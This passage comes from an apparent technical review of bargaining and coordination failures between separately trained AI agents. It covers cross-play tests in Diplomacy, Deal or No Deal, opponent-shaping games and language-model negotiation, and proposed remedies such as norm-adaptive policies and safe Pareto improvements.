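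They also identified these effects in equilibrium, so the results don't rule out the ordinary reading, but they do suggest another test for trained agents. The tester can retrain the agents many times with the other player's rewards hidden and see whether their demands change. Hiding the rewards should not make a convention that arose by chance any less common, but it would prevent the agents from using a principle that compares the players' payoffs.

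The distinction between a normative disagreement and an ordinary selection problem makes no difference when predicting what two frozen policies will earn together, and the ordinary account is simpler. The distinction matters when someone tries to repair the failure. Principals will accept any common rule if their agents merely use different levers, but when the agents favour different concerts, each principal has a reason to reject a rule that favours the other side. By that standard, the tit-for-tat agents of 2021 had a normative disagreement, because each followed the welfare function it was trained on. The LOLA agents had an ordinary selection problem, but in a game where their principals could still have disagreed about which rule to adopt.

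## Tests in larger games and with language-model agents

In the 2021 games, agents had few ways to agree and, in Bach or Stravinsky, no good way to recover from a mismatch. Larger games can offer more ways to cooperate, which gives separate training runs more chances to settle on different ones. But they can also let players make several offers or watch each other move, so players have time to notice a mismatch and adjust. Some later tests found severe failures, while others found mild ones or almost none. The choice of game and partner seems to matter at least as much as the game's size.

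### Two runs of a Diplomacy agent

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of its 34 supply centres. Players choose their orders simultaneously, and in the "no-press" version they can't talk. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play this version by self-play, without any human games. On each turn, the program approximates an equilibrium over a small set of candidate moves, plays it, and trains its networks on the result. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible moves, so the program also generates new candidates by making small changes to moves it already favours.

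Players in Diplomacy need temporary allies and conventions for coordinating with them. One unit can support another's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. Two allies must therefore choose the same target and the same unit to attack it, without discussing either choice. Several conventions may work equally well, as long as the players all expect the same one.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA with a different random seed, then had one agent from each run play against six copies of the other. Seven equally successful players would each average one-seventh of the score, or 14.3 per cent. The first run's agent scored 7.5 per cent against six from the second, and the second run's agent scored 3.2 per cent against six from the first. The standard errors were 1.0 and 0.7 percentage points.

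A difference in skill can't easily explain both results. If one run had produced a better player, that player should have scored above 14.3 per cent against six weaker ones. But the lone agent scored below that whichever run it came from, as we would expect if each run had its own way of cooperating.

The scores are shares of a fixed total, though, so they don't measure wasted surplus. When the outsider gets 3.2 per cent, the other six players average 16.1 per cent each. The scores also don't distinguish disputes from misunderstandings. Two allies may want the same supply centre, or they may agree on everything but write orders that don't match. The Diplomacy result is therefore closer to the one in Hanabi than to the clash of fairness norms in 2021. It shows that separate runs can be incompatible in a very large game where the players have conflicting interests.

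In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France plays Austria and one side's gain is the other's loss. A DORA agent trained for this version without seeing any human games averaged 78 per cent against top human players over 26 games, after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. An opponent trained specifically to exploit the agent won about 90 per cent of the time, so it was not a perfect equilibrium player. Still, unfamiliar opponents posed no obvious problem when the game required no cooperation.

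### Negotiators that can revise their offers

Deal or No Deal is much closer to ordinary bargaining. The players divide five to seven items, and each player's private values for the whole pool add up to 10. They take turns proposing a division, for up to ten turns in all, and both get nothing if they never agree. The first player can face more than 10¹³ distinguishable situations.

*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* describes a table of head-to-head results for 113 agents in this game, with a coin toss deciding who moves first, but prints the results for only five. One learned by ordinary self-play, and the other four came from a procedure that keeps adding agents, each trained to do well against a mixture of earlier ones. Two of the four were the most competitive of their kind, one was the most cooperative and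 one was the fairest. The next table gives the two players' combined payoff for each pair.

| | Self-play agent | Competitive 1 | Competitive 2 | Cooperative | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 9.70 | 8.73 | 8.22 | 12.68 | 12.42 |
| Competitive 1 | | 9.94 | 9.96 | 11.62 | 11.12 |
| Competitive 2 | | | 10.09 | 11.16 | 11.05 |
| Cooperative | | | | 13.34 | 13.22 |
| Fair | | | | | 13.05 |

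The mean on the diagonal, where each agent plays a copy of itself, is 11.22. The ten mixed pairs average 11.02, less than 2 per cent lower. This loss is much smaller than in Bach or Stravinsky, where it was total.

Two mixed pairs, each combining the self-play agent with a competitive one, earned a lower total than either agent's pairing with its own copy. With Competitive 2, the total was 8.22, about 17 per cent below the average of the two agents' totals with their own copies. Competitive 2 earned 3.20, compared with 5.04 when paired with its copy. The self-play agent earned 5.02, slightly more than the 4.85 it earned with its copy, so a principal that had trained it would have seen no sign of the loss in its own payoffs.

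The rules probably prevent worse failures. An excessive first demand doesn't end the negotiation, because the other player can counter. The cooperative and fair agents also search ahead during play and keep revising their estimate of the kind of opponent they face, while the Nash demand game doesn't let players adjust during play.

The five agents also make the full table look better than it is, because the researchers used that table to choose agents that earned a lot against the others, raised the combined payoff or kept the payoffs nearly equal. An agent that reached no deals with most of the pool would have had little chance of being either competitive or cooperative. The five also differ in training method and objective, so their results don't show what happens when only the seed differs.

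The researchers also tested the five agents with people, although none had trained on human data. In 547 games, people and agents reached a deal 96.2 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent in 483 games between people. These figures exclude games that ran out of time, which made up 15.2 per cent of games with agents and 6.3 per cent of games between people. Counting them all as failures would lower the deal rates to about 81.5 and 93.5 per cent, but this is too harsh because the agents waited about ten seconds before each move and each game lasted at most two minutes. Excluding them all is too lenient because long disputes are the most likely to run out of time.

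The self-play agent did much better with people than with a copy of itself, with an average joint total of 12.36 rather than 9.70. Some of this improvement seems to have come from people conceding, because they averaged 5.86 against this agent and 6.93 against each other. Testing a stubborn agent with people can therefore understate how hard it would be for another agent to deal with.

### Opponent shaping across methods and seeds

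LOLA was the first of the opponent-shaping methods, in which an agent acts to influence what its counterpart learns. As noted earlier, agents trained with two of LOLA's successors, Shaper and M-FOS, did badly together in a grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* includes a third method, the Good Shepherd, in the same test. Good Shepherd agents have no memory of earlier moves.

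Two Good Shepherd agents scored 0 with each other. Players in this game earn rewards only when they interact after collecting coins, so the pair probably never reached an interaction. With a Shaper agent, a Good Shepherd agent scored 20.23 and its partner scored 28.61, more than any agent earned with a partner of its own kind. With an M-FOS agent, the Good Shepherd agent scored 1.91 and its partner scored 1.35. The Good Shepherd and Shaper pair was the best in the test, but two of the worst pairs also combined different methods.

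The researchers trained every agent against simple learners. Even when two Shaper agents played each other, each faced a kind of partner it had never trained with, so the table also doesn't compare self-play with cross-play in the usual sense.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, ran a broader tournament in smaller games, including Stag Hunt and Chicken. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting the stag together, which earns them 4 each. In Chicken, each player can swerve or drive straight. If both swerve, they get 3 each. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and get 0 each.

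The next table shows average payoffs per round for three pairs of methods. POLA-OM* is a version of proximal LOLA (POLA) that estimates the opponent's policy from its moves.

| Pair | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and Shaper | 3.97 and 3.97 | 0.06 and 0.26 |
| M-FOS and POLA-OM* | 3.89 and 3.92 | 0.15 and 0.09 |
| Shaper and POLA-OM* | 3.91 and 3.93 | 0.11 and 0.03 |

All three pairs got at least 97 per cent of the best payoff in Stag Hunt. In Chicken, they wasted between 95 and 98 per cent of the surplus, if we treat a crash as the disagreement point. As in 2021, the same methods worked well together when the players wanted the same outcome and failed when each could gain by making the other give way.

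But separate training was not the main cause of the crashes. M-FOS, Shaper and POLA-OM* also had the three lowest scores in the tournament when they played copies of themselves in Chicken. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and Shaper learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against simple learners. M-FOS earned 3.91 per round against such a learner, close to the maximum of 4. An agent that has always won by driving straight has no reason to swerve, so two such agents crash through hard bargaining, whether they come from the same training run or different ones.

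Lee and colleagues' method, Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS), had better results across seeds. Training produces a learning rule instead of a finished policy. When two DUOS agents meet, each starts with a random policy and uses its rule to revise that policy after every match. They play 50 matches of 20 rounds each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs cooperated in 93.4 per cent of all rounds and 99.8 per cent of the final ones. Agents with rules from different training seeds followed a similar path to cooperation.

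The paper's tables combine pairs of agents from the same seed with pairs from different seeds, so they don't give a separate cross-play score. The combined average was 2.93 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2.92 in Chicken, where mutual cooperation or mutual swerving would have earned 3. The agents played Chicken using rules trained only on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

This is encouraging, but both games resemble the comparison games of 2021 more than the games where bargaining failed, because the utilitarian and egalitarian functions agree on mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and on mutual swerving in Chicken. DUOS agents also work out their agreement after they meet, over as many as 1,000 rounds, and two firms whose agents negotiate a single contract can't rely on having that opportunity.

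Compatibility between seeds did not carry over to pairings with other methods either. In Chicken, DUOS earned 0.11 per round against M-FOS, which earned 0.30, and 0.07 against Shaper, which earned 0.27. A tester who paired only different seeds of DUOS would have found almost nothing wrong. The earlier finding that different seeds can substitute for separate implementations came from one coordination method in a cooperative game. This tournament suggests that the finding doesn't hold when principals use different methods and have conflicting interests.

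Two principals that choose the same method may still get different kinds of agent. Lee and colleagues tried to include Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that relies on estimates of the opponent's values. They left it out because they found no released code for its Prisoner's Dilemma experiment and their reconstruction did not match the published result with any of six seeds.

### Why separately trained drivers got along

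*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (February 2026) provides the best evidence that cross-play can nearly match self-play. Its simulated drivers came from separate runs of one method in a much richer environment than Bach or Stravinsky, so the result deserves weight, but it is unclear whether the drivers had anything to disagree about.

In the grid traffic game of Lerer and Peysakhovich, drivers had no reason to prefer one side of the road, so each training run had to settle on a side. A real city's road layout can favour one side before training begins. If every run trains on the same streets, the layout acts as a shared signal and removes much of that choice.

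Drivers can also correct a misunderstanding while it is happening. If two drivers both stop at a junction, they lose a little time, but one can then start to move and show the other what they intend. Players in Bach or Stravinsky cannot do this within a round.

The drivers' interests conflict too, since each would rather go first. But a driver who waits loses only a few seconds, while one who crashes may lose everything, so almost any rule about who goes first is better for both than a collision. A success rate may not reflect which driver had to wait. The choice of saved versions for the test may also have excluded drivers with unusual habits.

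A harder version of the test could use a road wide enough for only one car, with two drivers who lose different amounts by waiting. One principal might want to minimize the total loss from waiting, while the other might want both drivers to wait equally often. The road layout would no longer determine who should go first, so the tester could see whether separately trained drivers still got through.

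### Untuned and tuned language models

A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing before it negotiates, much of it about sharing, haggling and fairness. If two principals use the same model without training it further for the task, their agents are the same policy with different instructions. These agents came from one training run but never learned to divide this particular gain with each other, so pairing them is a different test from pairing agents that practised together until they agreed.

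In the resource game of Yao, Zou and Hawkins (May 2026), mixed pairs of models often did better than identical pairs when the conflict of interest was strong. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini wasted more of the available reward than GPT-5 Mini did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, another company's model, even though the copies shared all their training data and parameters and could talk before choosing.

A simple version of the demand game shows how this can happen. Suppose model X demands 60 out of 100 in either seat and model Y demands 40. Two copies of X get nothing, and two copies of Y leave 20 unclaimed. The mixed pair does best, dividing the whole sum because its demands add up to 100, even though the models share no convention. Similarity helps in games where players must choose the same thing, but when players divide something, each claim has to leave room for the other, and two identical negotiators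 can easily make the same claim.

The agents in Deal or No Deal fit this pattern. Two copies of the self-play agent earned 9.70 in total, while the self-play agent and the cooperative agent earned 12.68, of which the self-play agent took 7.05. It is uncertain whether the same pattern explains the language-model result. If it does, the payoffs should show one model regularly giving way to the other. A principal whose model always gives way might then do poorly in mixed pairs, even if those pairs look efficient.

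These comparisons don't isolate the effect of separate training, so they can't show how separately trained copies of one model would behave. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ in their developers, data, methods and design, and any of these could have caused the difference in results. The comparisons are still useful for learning how these commercial products interact.

Reinforcement learning on a negotiation task makes language models more like the agents of 2021, because it adapts them to particular partners and rewards. It can also make agreement less common, as it did in some settings of *Used Car Salesbots?*, despite whatever the models had learned from human writing about reaching a deal.

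The choice of test partner is especially important for tuned models. If a tester pairs a tuned model only with the partner from its own seed, they get a self-play score, however many negotiations they run. Pairing a tuned buyer with a seller it didn't train with is a better test of how it bargains with unfamiliar partners. But if the seller is an ordinary model with no training on the task, it may accept whatever terms the buyer learned in training. The test can expose a clash between learned agreements only if the seller has learned its own agreement with another buyer.

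### Does shared training data supply a common convention?

Principals might hope that their language models will reach agreements because the models learned from much the same human writing. People already have conventions for dividing things, and models could learn them from this writing without any contact between the principals. Lerer and Peysakhovich added observations to self-play for a similar purpose.

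Testing this claim requires separately trained copies of one method, with and without the shared data. Most of the available studies vary something else.

| Test | What the researchers paired | Does it isolate separate training? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, by Bakhtin and colleagues | Two seeds, one agent against six | Yes |
| DUOS, by Lee and colleagues | Different seeds of one learning rule | Partly, because the agents went on learning together |
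| Driving | Five seeds in every pairing | Yes |
| Deal or No Deal | Five agents with different methods or objectives | No |
| Shaper, M-FOS and Good Shepherd | Three methods | No |
| Resource game, by Yao and colleagues | Commercial language models | No |

The most direct evidence about shared data comes from the other Diplomacy agents that Bakhtin and colleagues tested. One of them, SearchBot, combines a policy learned from human games with search during play. They retrained it with a different type of network, and one retrained agent playing against six original SearchBots scored 13.9 per cent (standard error 1.7 points), close to an equal share of one seventh. Two DORA agents that differed only in their random seed had scored 7.5 and 3.2 per cent in the same kind of test.

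The two versions seem about equally strong. Among six copies of a weaker agent, DipNet, the original scored 49.4 per cent and the retrained version 48.1. So the new network probably didn't make the agent both stronger and less compatible, with the two effects cancelling out. Agents that learn from the same human games seem able to work together even when their networks differ. The researchers didn't report the reverse test, with one original SearchBot among six retrained ones.

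SearchBot's policy imitates people, so it doesn't test whether shared conventions survive reinforcement learning. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent by reinforcement learning, starting from networks trained on human games. Among six SearchBots, it scored 36.3 per cent, while DORA scored 11.0. Starting from human play therefore seems to have produced a way of playing that worked much better among agents that had also learned from human games. Each agent also did badly among six copies of the other, with DORA scoring 2.2 per cent and the human-based agent 3.2.

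The agents differed in more than their starting points. The human-based agent performed best when the researchers kept its original human-trained network as the source of candidate moves throughout training, and stopped training early. Both choices kept it close to human play. Shared data alone may therefore not keep heavily tuned language models compatible, because the common starting point may matter less the more freely reinforcement learning can change a model. Bakhtin and colleagues didn't pair two separately trained versions of the human-based agent, which would have shown whether the common start was enough.

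Even if shared data removes differences in arbitrary conventions, it may not settle disputes about fairness. Human writing contains more than one rule for dividing a gain, and offers in the ultimatum game varied widely between societies. A language model can argue for the largest total or for equal shares. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, two copies of one model could each make a reasonable argument for the concert that its own principal prefers, and their common training would make both arguments more fluent without settling the dispute.

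A tester could separate these possibilities by tuning several copies of one base model on an asymmetric bargaining game, changing only the random seed, and then measuring cross-play between every pair. A second set of copies would learn different welfare functions. If agents with the same welfare function agreed and agents with different ones failed to agree, the agents would have gotten shared conventions from their common data, but not a shared idea of fairness. Repeating the test with longer tuning would show how soon the shared conventions disappear, and using a second base model would show whether they depend on the agents having the same developer.

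## Making agents able to agree, and testing them again

Two agents that share every convention can still fail to agree if each can follow only one idea of fairness. In November 2021, Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms depending on what they have observed. Formally, such a policy has a set of at least two norms and a rule that selects one after every possible history of play. The rule must select each norm after at least one history, so a policy that lists two norms but only ever follows one does not qualify.

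### Tit-for-tat with several norms

Their example builds on amTFT(w), the tit-for-tat algorithm that follows the plan that maximizes one welfare function, w, and punishes a partner that gains by departing from it. The new version, amTFT(W), uses a set W of welfare functions and works in three steps.

1. The agent picks a welfare function from W, at random or in order of preference, and follows its plan.
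2. If the counterpart departs from that plan, the agent checks whether the counterpart is merely following another acceptable welfare function. If so, the agent draws again from W and follows the function it draws.
3. If the counterpart has really defected, the agent punishes it, as the original algorithm does.

Because the agent looks for another norm before it punishes, it doesn't have to treat a fair move as cheating. In the earlier example from the bargaining Coin Game, a utilitarian red agent punishes blue for taking a Disagreement coin. If red also accepts the inequity-averse function, it can recognise that blue's move fits that function's plan, and draw again instead of punishing. If blue takes every Disagreement coin it can reach, its moves fit neither function's plan, and red still punishes.

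In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the one-norm agents had no way to respond to a mismatch. Suppose a flexible player 1 notices a mismatch after one round and then picks a concert at random, with equal probability, each round until the two players match. If it starts at Bach and its counterpart always goes to Stravinsky, they miss each other in two rounds on average, a tenth of a 20-round game. This kind of flexibility doesn't help if the agents meet for only one round, because player 1 learns of the mismatch too late. In the repeated game, Stastny and colleagues found that coordination failed only when the two agents' sets of welfare functions had none in common.

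An agent can also favour one norm when it draws. Suppose player 1 draws Bach 90 per cent of the time and player 2 draws either concert with equal probability. They still match in half of all draws, so agreement takes no longer, but 90 per cent of those matches are on Bach, which benefits player 1 at player 2's expense. If player 2 responds by drawing Stravinsky 90 per cent of the time, they match in only 18 per cent of draws. They then fail to match about 4.6 times on average before settling, and each concert is again equally likely.

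### The bargaining Coin Game scores

Stastny and colleagues tested flexible agents in the bargaining Coin Game, using the same normalised score as before. All of these scores come from cross-play.

| | Second agent utilitarian only | Second agent inequity-averse only | Second agent accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First agent inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
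| First agent accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score of the pair that got 0.12 rises to 0.69 if only the second agent accepts both norms, and to 0.91 if only the first agent does or if both do. Therefore, one agent that accepts both norms is enough to avoid the severe failure.

Flexibility also seems to have a downside. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, but the score fell to 0.69 when the second agent also accepted the inequity-averse function. The second agent could have followed the utilitarian plan throughout, so the extra norm probably caused the drop. That agent may have mistaken a clumsy move for a sign of the other norm, switched, and then been punished by its utilitarian partner. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim by Stastny and colleagues that adding norms to a one-norm agent leaves neither player worse off. But the table has no standard errors, and the score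 doesn't show each player's payoff.

Some agents with only one norm did at least as well as the flexible ones. In the first seat, the inequity-averse agent scored 0.92 and 0.95 with the two kinds of one-norm partner, while the flexible agent scored 0.85 and 0.91. In the second seat, the utilitarian agent averaged 0.87 with one-norm partners, and the flexible agent averaged 0.82. If the earlier account of this game is right, these one-norm agents were following the norm that favoured the other seat. If so, an agent can avoid breakdowns by always giving way, and a joint score doesn't show how much its principal loses as a result.

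### Announcing acceptable norms is a game of Chicken

Agents that can communicate could look for a shared norm before they play. In a protocol from the March 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues, each agent announces a list of norms, in the form of welfare functions, and one is picked at random from those on both lists. Each principal trains a separate policy for every welfare function on its agent's list. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, agents whose lists don't overlap each go to their own favourite concert.

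The next table shows the payoffs when each agent lists either both functions or only its favourite.

| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts both | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| Player 1 insists on Bach | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

This is a game of Chicken. Each principal does best by insisting while the other is flexible, but both do worst if both insist. Two flexible agents are therefore not in equilibrium, although the draft argues that flexibility still seems reasonable because it avoids the breakdown. (The draft's text gives the breakdown payoffs as (1.0, 0.3), while its table has (0, 0). The game is Chicken with either pair.)

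The protocol can still reduce the loss. The game has two equilibria in which one side insists and the other is flexible, and a third in which each principal insists with probability 1/3. In the third, their agents fail to agree in 1/9 of meetings. Without the protocol, players in the corresponding equilibrium of a single round of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky go to different concerts 5/9 of the time.

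The order in which principals commit also matters. If principal 1 can publish a binding list first, it will list only Bach, and principal 2 will do best to accept both. As in Schelling's house sale, a visible commitment gives an advantage, but if both principals try to commit first, they may end up with nothing.

The draft describes two further problems with the random draw. Players may disagree about the probabilities, which creates another bargaining problem. A random choice between two efficient agreements can also be inefficient. For example, if a third agreement worth (3.4, 1.8) were available, both players would prefer it to a fair coin flip between (4, 1) and (2, 2).

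### How much surplus exploitability can save

Any policy that can't be exploited must accept some loss when it meets an incompatible policy. Suppose one training run has reached an equilibrium at Bach, with payoffs (4, 1), and another has reached one at Stravinsky, with payoffs (2, 2). Player 1 comes from the Bach run and player 2 from the Stravinsky run, so each follows the norm it prefers.

Player 1's training partner earned 1 and player 2's earned 2. As in the cross-play matrix, no other counterpart can earn more against an equilibrium policy than its training partner did. When the two meet,

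V₁ ≤ 2 and V₂ ≤ 1

At best, then, they get (2, 1), which they could reach by going to Bach a third of the time, to Stravinsky a third of the time and to different concerts the rest of the time. The frontier measure compares V₁ + 2V₂ with its maximum of 6. Here V₁ + 2V₂ is at most 4, so they waste at least a third of the surplus, even if they can exchange messages. The argument gives only an upper bound, and many equilibrium policies do worse.

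In their November 2021 appendix, Stastny and colleagues state more generally that each player gets at most the lower of its two equilibrium payoffs, regardless of which run each policy comes from. This limit can fail when mismatches yield a positive payoff, as an earlier example showed, and also when they yield nothing.

Suppose player 1 starts with Stravinsky but switches permanently to Bach if player 2 ever chooses Bach. This policy is in equilibrium with a player 2 that always chooses Stravinsky, because player 2 would only lose by switching. If player 1 is instead paired with a player 2 from a Bach run that always chooses Bach, they choose differently in the first round and then get (4, 1) in every later round. Player 1's average approaches 4, although the general statement limits it to 2.

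The general statement therefore needs the condition that each player holds its own favourite norm. In the counterexample, player 1 switches only to Bach, the concert it prefers, so player 2 cannot exploit its flexibility. If player 1 instead opened with Bach and gave way to Stravinsky, player 2 could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by insisting on Stravinsky, so player 1's policy would no longer be in equilibrium with a partner that goes to Bach.

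The same inequalities show how much exploitability it takes to avoid waste. Let e₂ be the most that any player 2 can earn against player 1's policy beyond the 1 it gets by accepting Bach. Let e₁ be the most that any player 1 can earn against player 2's policy beyond the 2 it gets by accepting Stravinsky. Then V₁ ≤ 2 + e₁ and V₂ ≤ 1 + e₂, so

waste ≥ (2 − e₁ − 2e₂)/6

If neither policy is exploitable, the minimum is 1/3. It reaches zero only when e₁ + 2e₂ is at least 2. Player 1 can meet this condition alone by being willing to accept Stravinsky, which makes e₂ equal to 1. The players can also meet it together, with e₁ at 1 and e₂ at 0.5, which is just enough to allow (3, 1.5).

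### What principals can agree in advance

Principals can avoid the problem by agreeing on a welfare function before they train their agents. Stastny and colleagues note in their March 2021 draft that this may be easy in games as small as theirs, but that full agreement is likely to be intractable for complex systems. They call for methods that capture most of the benefit without requiring the principals to exchange much information.

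Depending on which welfare function the principals choose, they may also have to agree on the inequality weight β, the scale of the rewards, the disagreement point or, if their agents take turns, which concert comes first.

Principals may find it easier to agree before they know which seat their agents will occupy. Suppose each firm expects to occupy each seat half the time. Always going to Bach gives it an average of 2.5, always going to Stravinsky gives it 2, and alternating between the two gives it 2.25. Both firms then prefer Bach, even though they would disagree if one were always player 1. This doesn't help the supplier and the retailer in the opening example, because neither will ever take the other's seat.

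The principals could also agree only on a fallback. Suppose player 1's agent accepts Bach or taking turns, player 2's agent accepts Stravinsky or taking turns, and both know which concert comes first. Taking turns is the only norm on both lists, so the announcement protocol selects it and the players get (3, 1.5). Neither agent gains by removing it from its list, because both players would then get nothing. These two agents, unlike two that accept everything, are in equilibrium. The principals still have to agree on the fallback, and principal 1 would prefer one with more Bach.

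### Programs that renegotiate a breakdown

If principals can't agree on who gets what, they may still be able to make a breakdown less damaging. Suppose two states expect to fight over a territory. They could avoid the fighting by instead holding a lottery that gives each state the same chance of getting the territory as the war would. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the players act that never leaves either worse off than it would otherwise have been and sometimes leaves at least one better off.

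*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies this idea for programs that can read each other's source code. In its example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both get nothing.

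Programs that can read each other's code may still fail to agree. Each principal may expect the other's program to demand the other's favourite slot but give way to any program that always demands the remaining slot. The best response is to submit a program that always demands one's own favourite. If both principals do this, they get (0, 0).

A renegotiating program contains an ordinary program as its default. It checks whether the counterpart can renegotiate too, and works out what would happen if both played their defaults. If both programs specify the same improvement on that outcome, they play it. Otherwise, they play their defaults. In the scheduling example, if their defaults would give (0, 0), they could choose slot 3 instead, worth (1, 1).

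The players might then disagree about the improvement, since player 1 would rather replace (0, 0) with slot 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. Under their assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both players at least their own lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is 1 for each in the scheduling example.

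A player can offer this much without weakening its position, because the counterpart gets no more than it would in the efficient outcome it likes least. A more generous offer could give the counterpart a reason to reject the outcomes the player likes best. The offer also has to depend on the other program. If player 1 always included (1, 1), the rule might pick it even when the two sets already overlapped at an outcome better for player 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no higher payoff is guaranteed in general. Even if the programs renegotiate many times and improve the outcome in every round, they may finish only slightly above this minimum.

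The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and recognise whether a counterpart renegotiates, and that everyone knows the payoffs. Each player is also assumed to be certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the minimum offer to its set. Finally, the result assumes that when two programs have the same expected payoff, players choose the one that accepts more outcomes.

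Neural networks are hard to read as programs in this way. A principal could place its frozen policy inside a short, readable program as the default, and the two programs could simulate the policies to find out what would happen. But the principals would then have to give working copies of their agents to each other or to a trusted third party.

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the guaranteed minimum is (2, 1), because every efficient outcome gives player 1 at least 2 and player 2 at least 1. These payoffs are also the upper limit for unexploitable policies. With them as a minimum, a complete breakdown wastes at most a third of the surplus instead of all of it.

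The floor can also change how principals choose their agents. If (2, 1) replaces (0, 0) in the Chicken table above, player 1 gets 2 against a player 2 that insists on Stravinsky, whether or not player 1 gives way. Player 1 still gains by insisting when player 2 is flexible. The same is true for player 2, so neither principal has a reason to choose a flexible agent. If both agents insist, they waste a third of the surplus every time, compared with 11 per cent on average in the equilibrium where each insisted a third of the time. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes each player's beliefs about the other's program as given. A change that is safe for every fixed pair of agents can therefore increase waste once principals adjust to it.

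### Improvements that preserve the incentives

A different kind of safe Pareto improvement avoids this effect by keeping the structure of the game the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, illustrate it with two assumptions. The first is that players never choose an action that is strictly worse than another action no matter what the other players do. The second is that they play two games the same way if one can be turned into the other by renaming actions and, for each player, multiplying the payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

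They compare two versions of Chicken, one of which has an extra action that no sensible player would choose. With that action removed, each payoff x in the first version becomes 2x + 4 in the second, so every outcome is better for both players. Both players should therefore prefer the second version, even if they disagree about who would swerve.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, create such versions with token games. The players commit to real actions, and in some cases payments, that depend on which symbolic actions they then choose. The symbolic actions have no effect of their own. Their theorems imply that asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has no safe improvement of this kind without payments. Neither (4, 1) nor (2, 2) can improve for one player without getting worse for the other, so a safe improvement must leave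 both unchanged, which fixes the scale of each player's payoffs.

If the players can pay each other, an improvement exists, but only for player 1. The next table shows the largest one.

| Token result | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How the players produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | Go to Bach |
| Both choose Stravinsky | (2, 2) | (3, 2) | Go to Bach, and player 1 pays player 2 1 |
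| Different choices | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | Go to Bach with probability 0.4, and player 2 pays player 1 0.4 on average |

Each original payoff v of player 1 becomes 2 + v/2, and player 2's payoffs don't change. The incentives therefore stay the same, and player 2's principal gains nothing by agreeing. Player 1's principal can't offer player 2's principal a fixed fee to agree, because player 1 would then get less than 4 when both agents choose Bach, and the change would no longer be safe.

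The scheme assumes that agents play both versions alike. This is safe for frozen agents, because a frozen policy chooses its actions in the same way whatever the principals do with the result. The assumption may fail if the principals retrain their agents on the new payoffs. A utilitarian agent preferred Bach when the totals were 5 and 4, but both totals are now 5, so it may settle on either concert. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions don't have this problem, because rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't affect which agreement they select.

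Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider selling the unused surplus to an outsider. Whatever the token result, the principals go to Bach, which produces a total of 5. They divide this so that each principal gets its original payoff for the token result and the outsider gets the remainder, having bought the right to it in advance. The LOLA agents of March 2021 together earned about 2 per round in cross-play, so the remainder would have averaged about 3. An outsider who expected this could pay up to 3 per round, and at that price each principal would gain 1.5 whatever its agent did. The outsider must have no influence on play, and the players must not learn the price until afterwards, because it could change what they expect of each other. A published cross-play matrix would help the outsider set the price.

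### How often safe improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often their methods work in 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player. They drew each payoff independently from between 0 and 1.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| Commit to one outcome in advance | 7.5% |
| Give the agents different payoffs to play for | 6.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
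| Token game in which players can destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% |

Payments make safe improvements much more common, but in 71 per cent of the games where payments make a safe improvement possible, only one player can gain. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is one of these games.

When both players can gain, they may want different improvements. With payments, their favourites differed in 8.4 per cent of all games. If they adopted one player's favourite, the other received on average 8.6 per cent of the most it could have gained. Under the Nash solution, each received about 62 per cent. Giving the agents different payoffs to play for rarely produced an improvement, but when it did, both players nearly always preferred the same one.

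These figures describe random tables of payoffs, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld trained no agents. Real bargaining problems have more structure than random games, so 46.3 per cent isn't an estimate of the share of real disputes the method could help with. The study also assumes that players can make binding commitments and transfer payoffs without loss.

### Testing the repaired agents

After changing the agents, the tester should retrain them with new seeds. If the tester used the old runs to choose the list of norms or the punishment threshold, the new method may look good only because it suits those runs. The old and new agents should also bargain with the same held-out counterparts, so that neither group scores higher because its counterparts were easier to bargain with.

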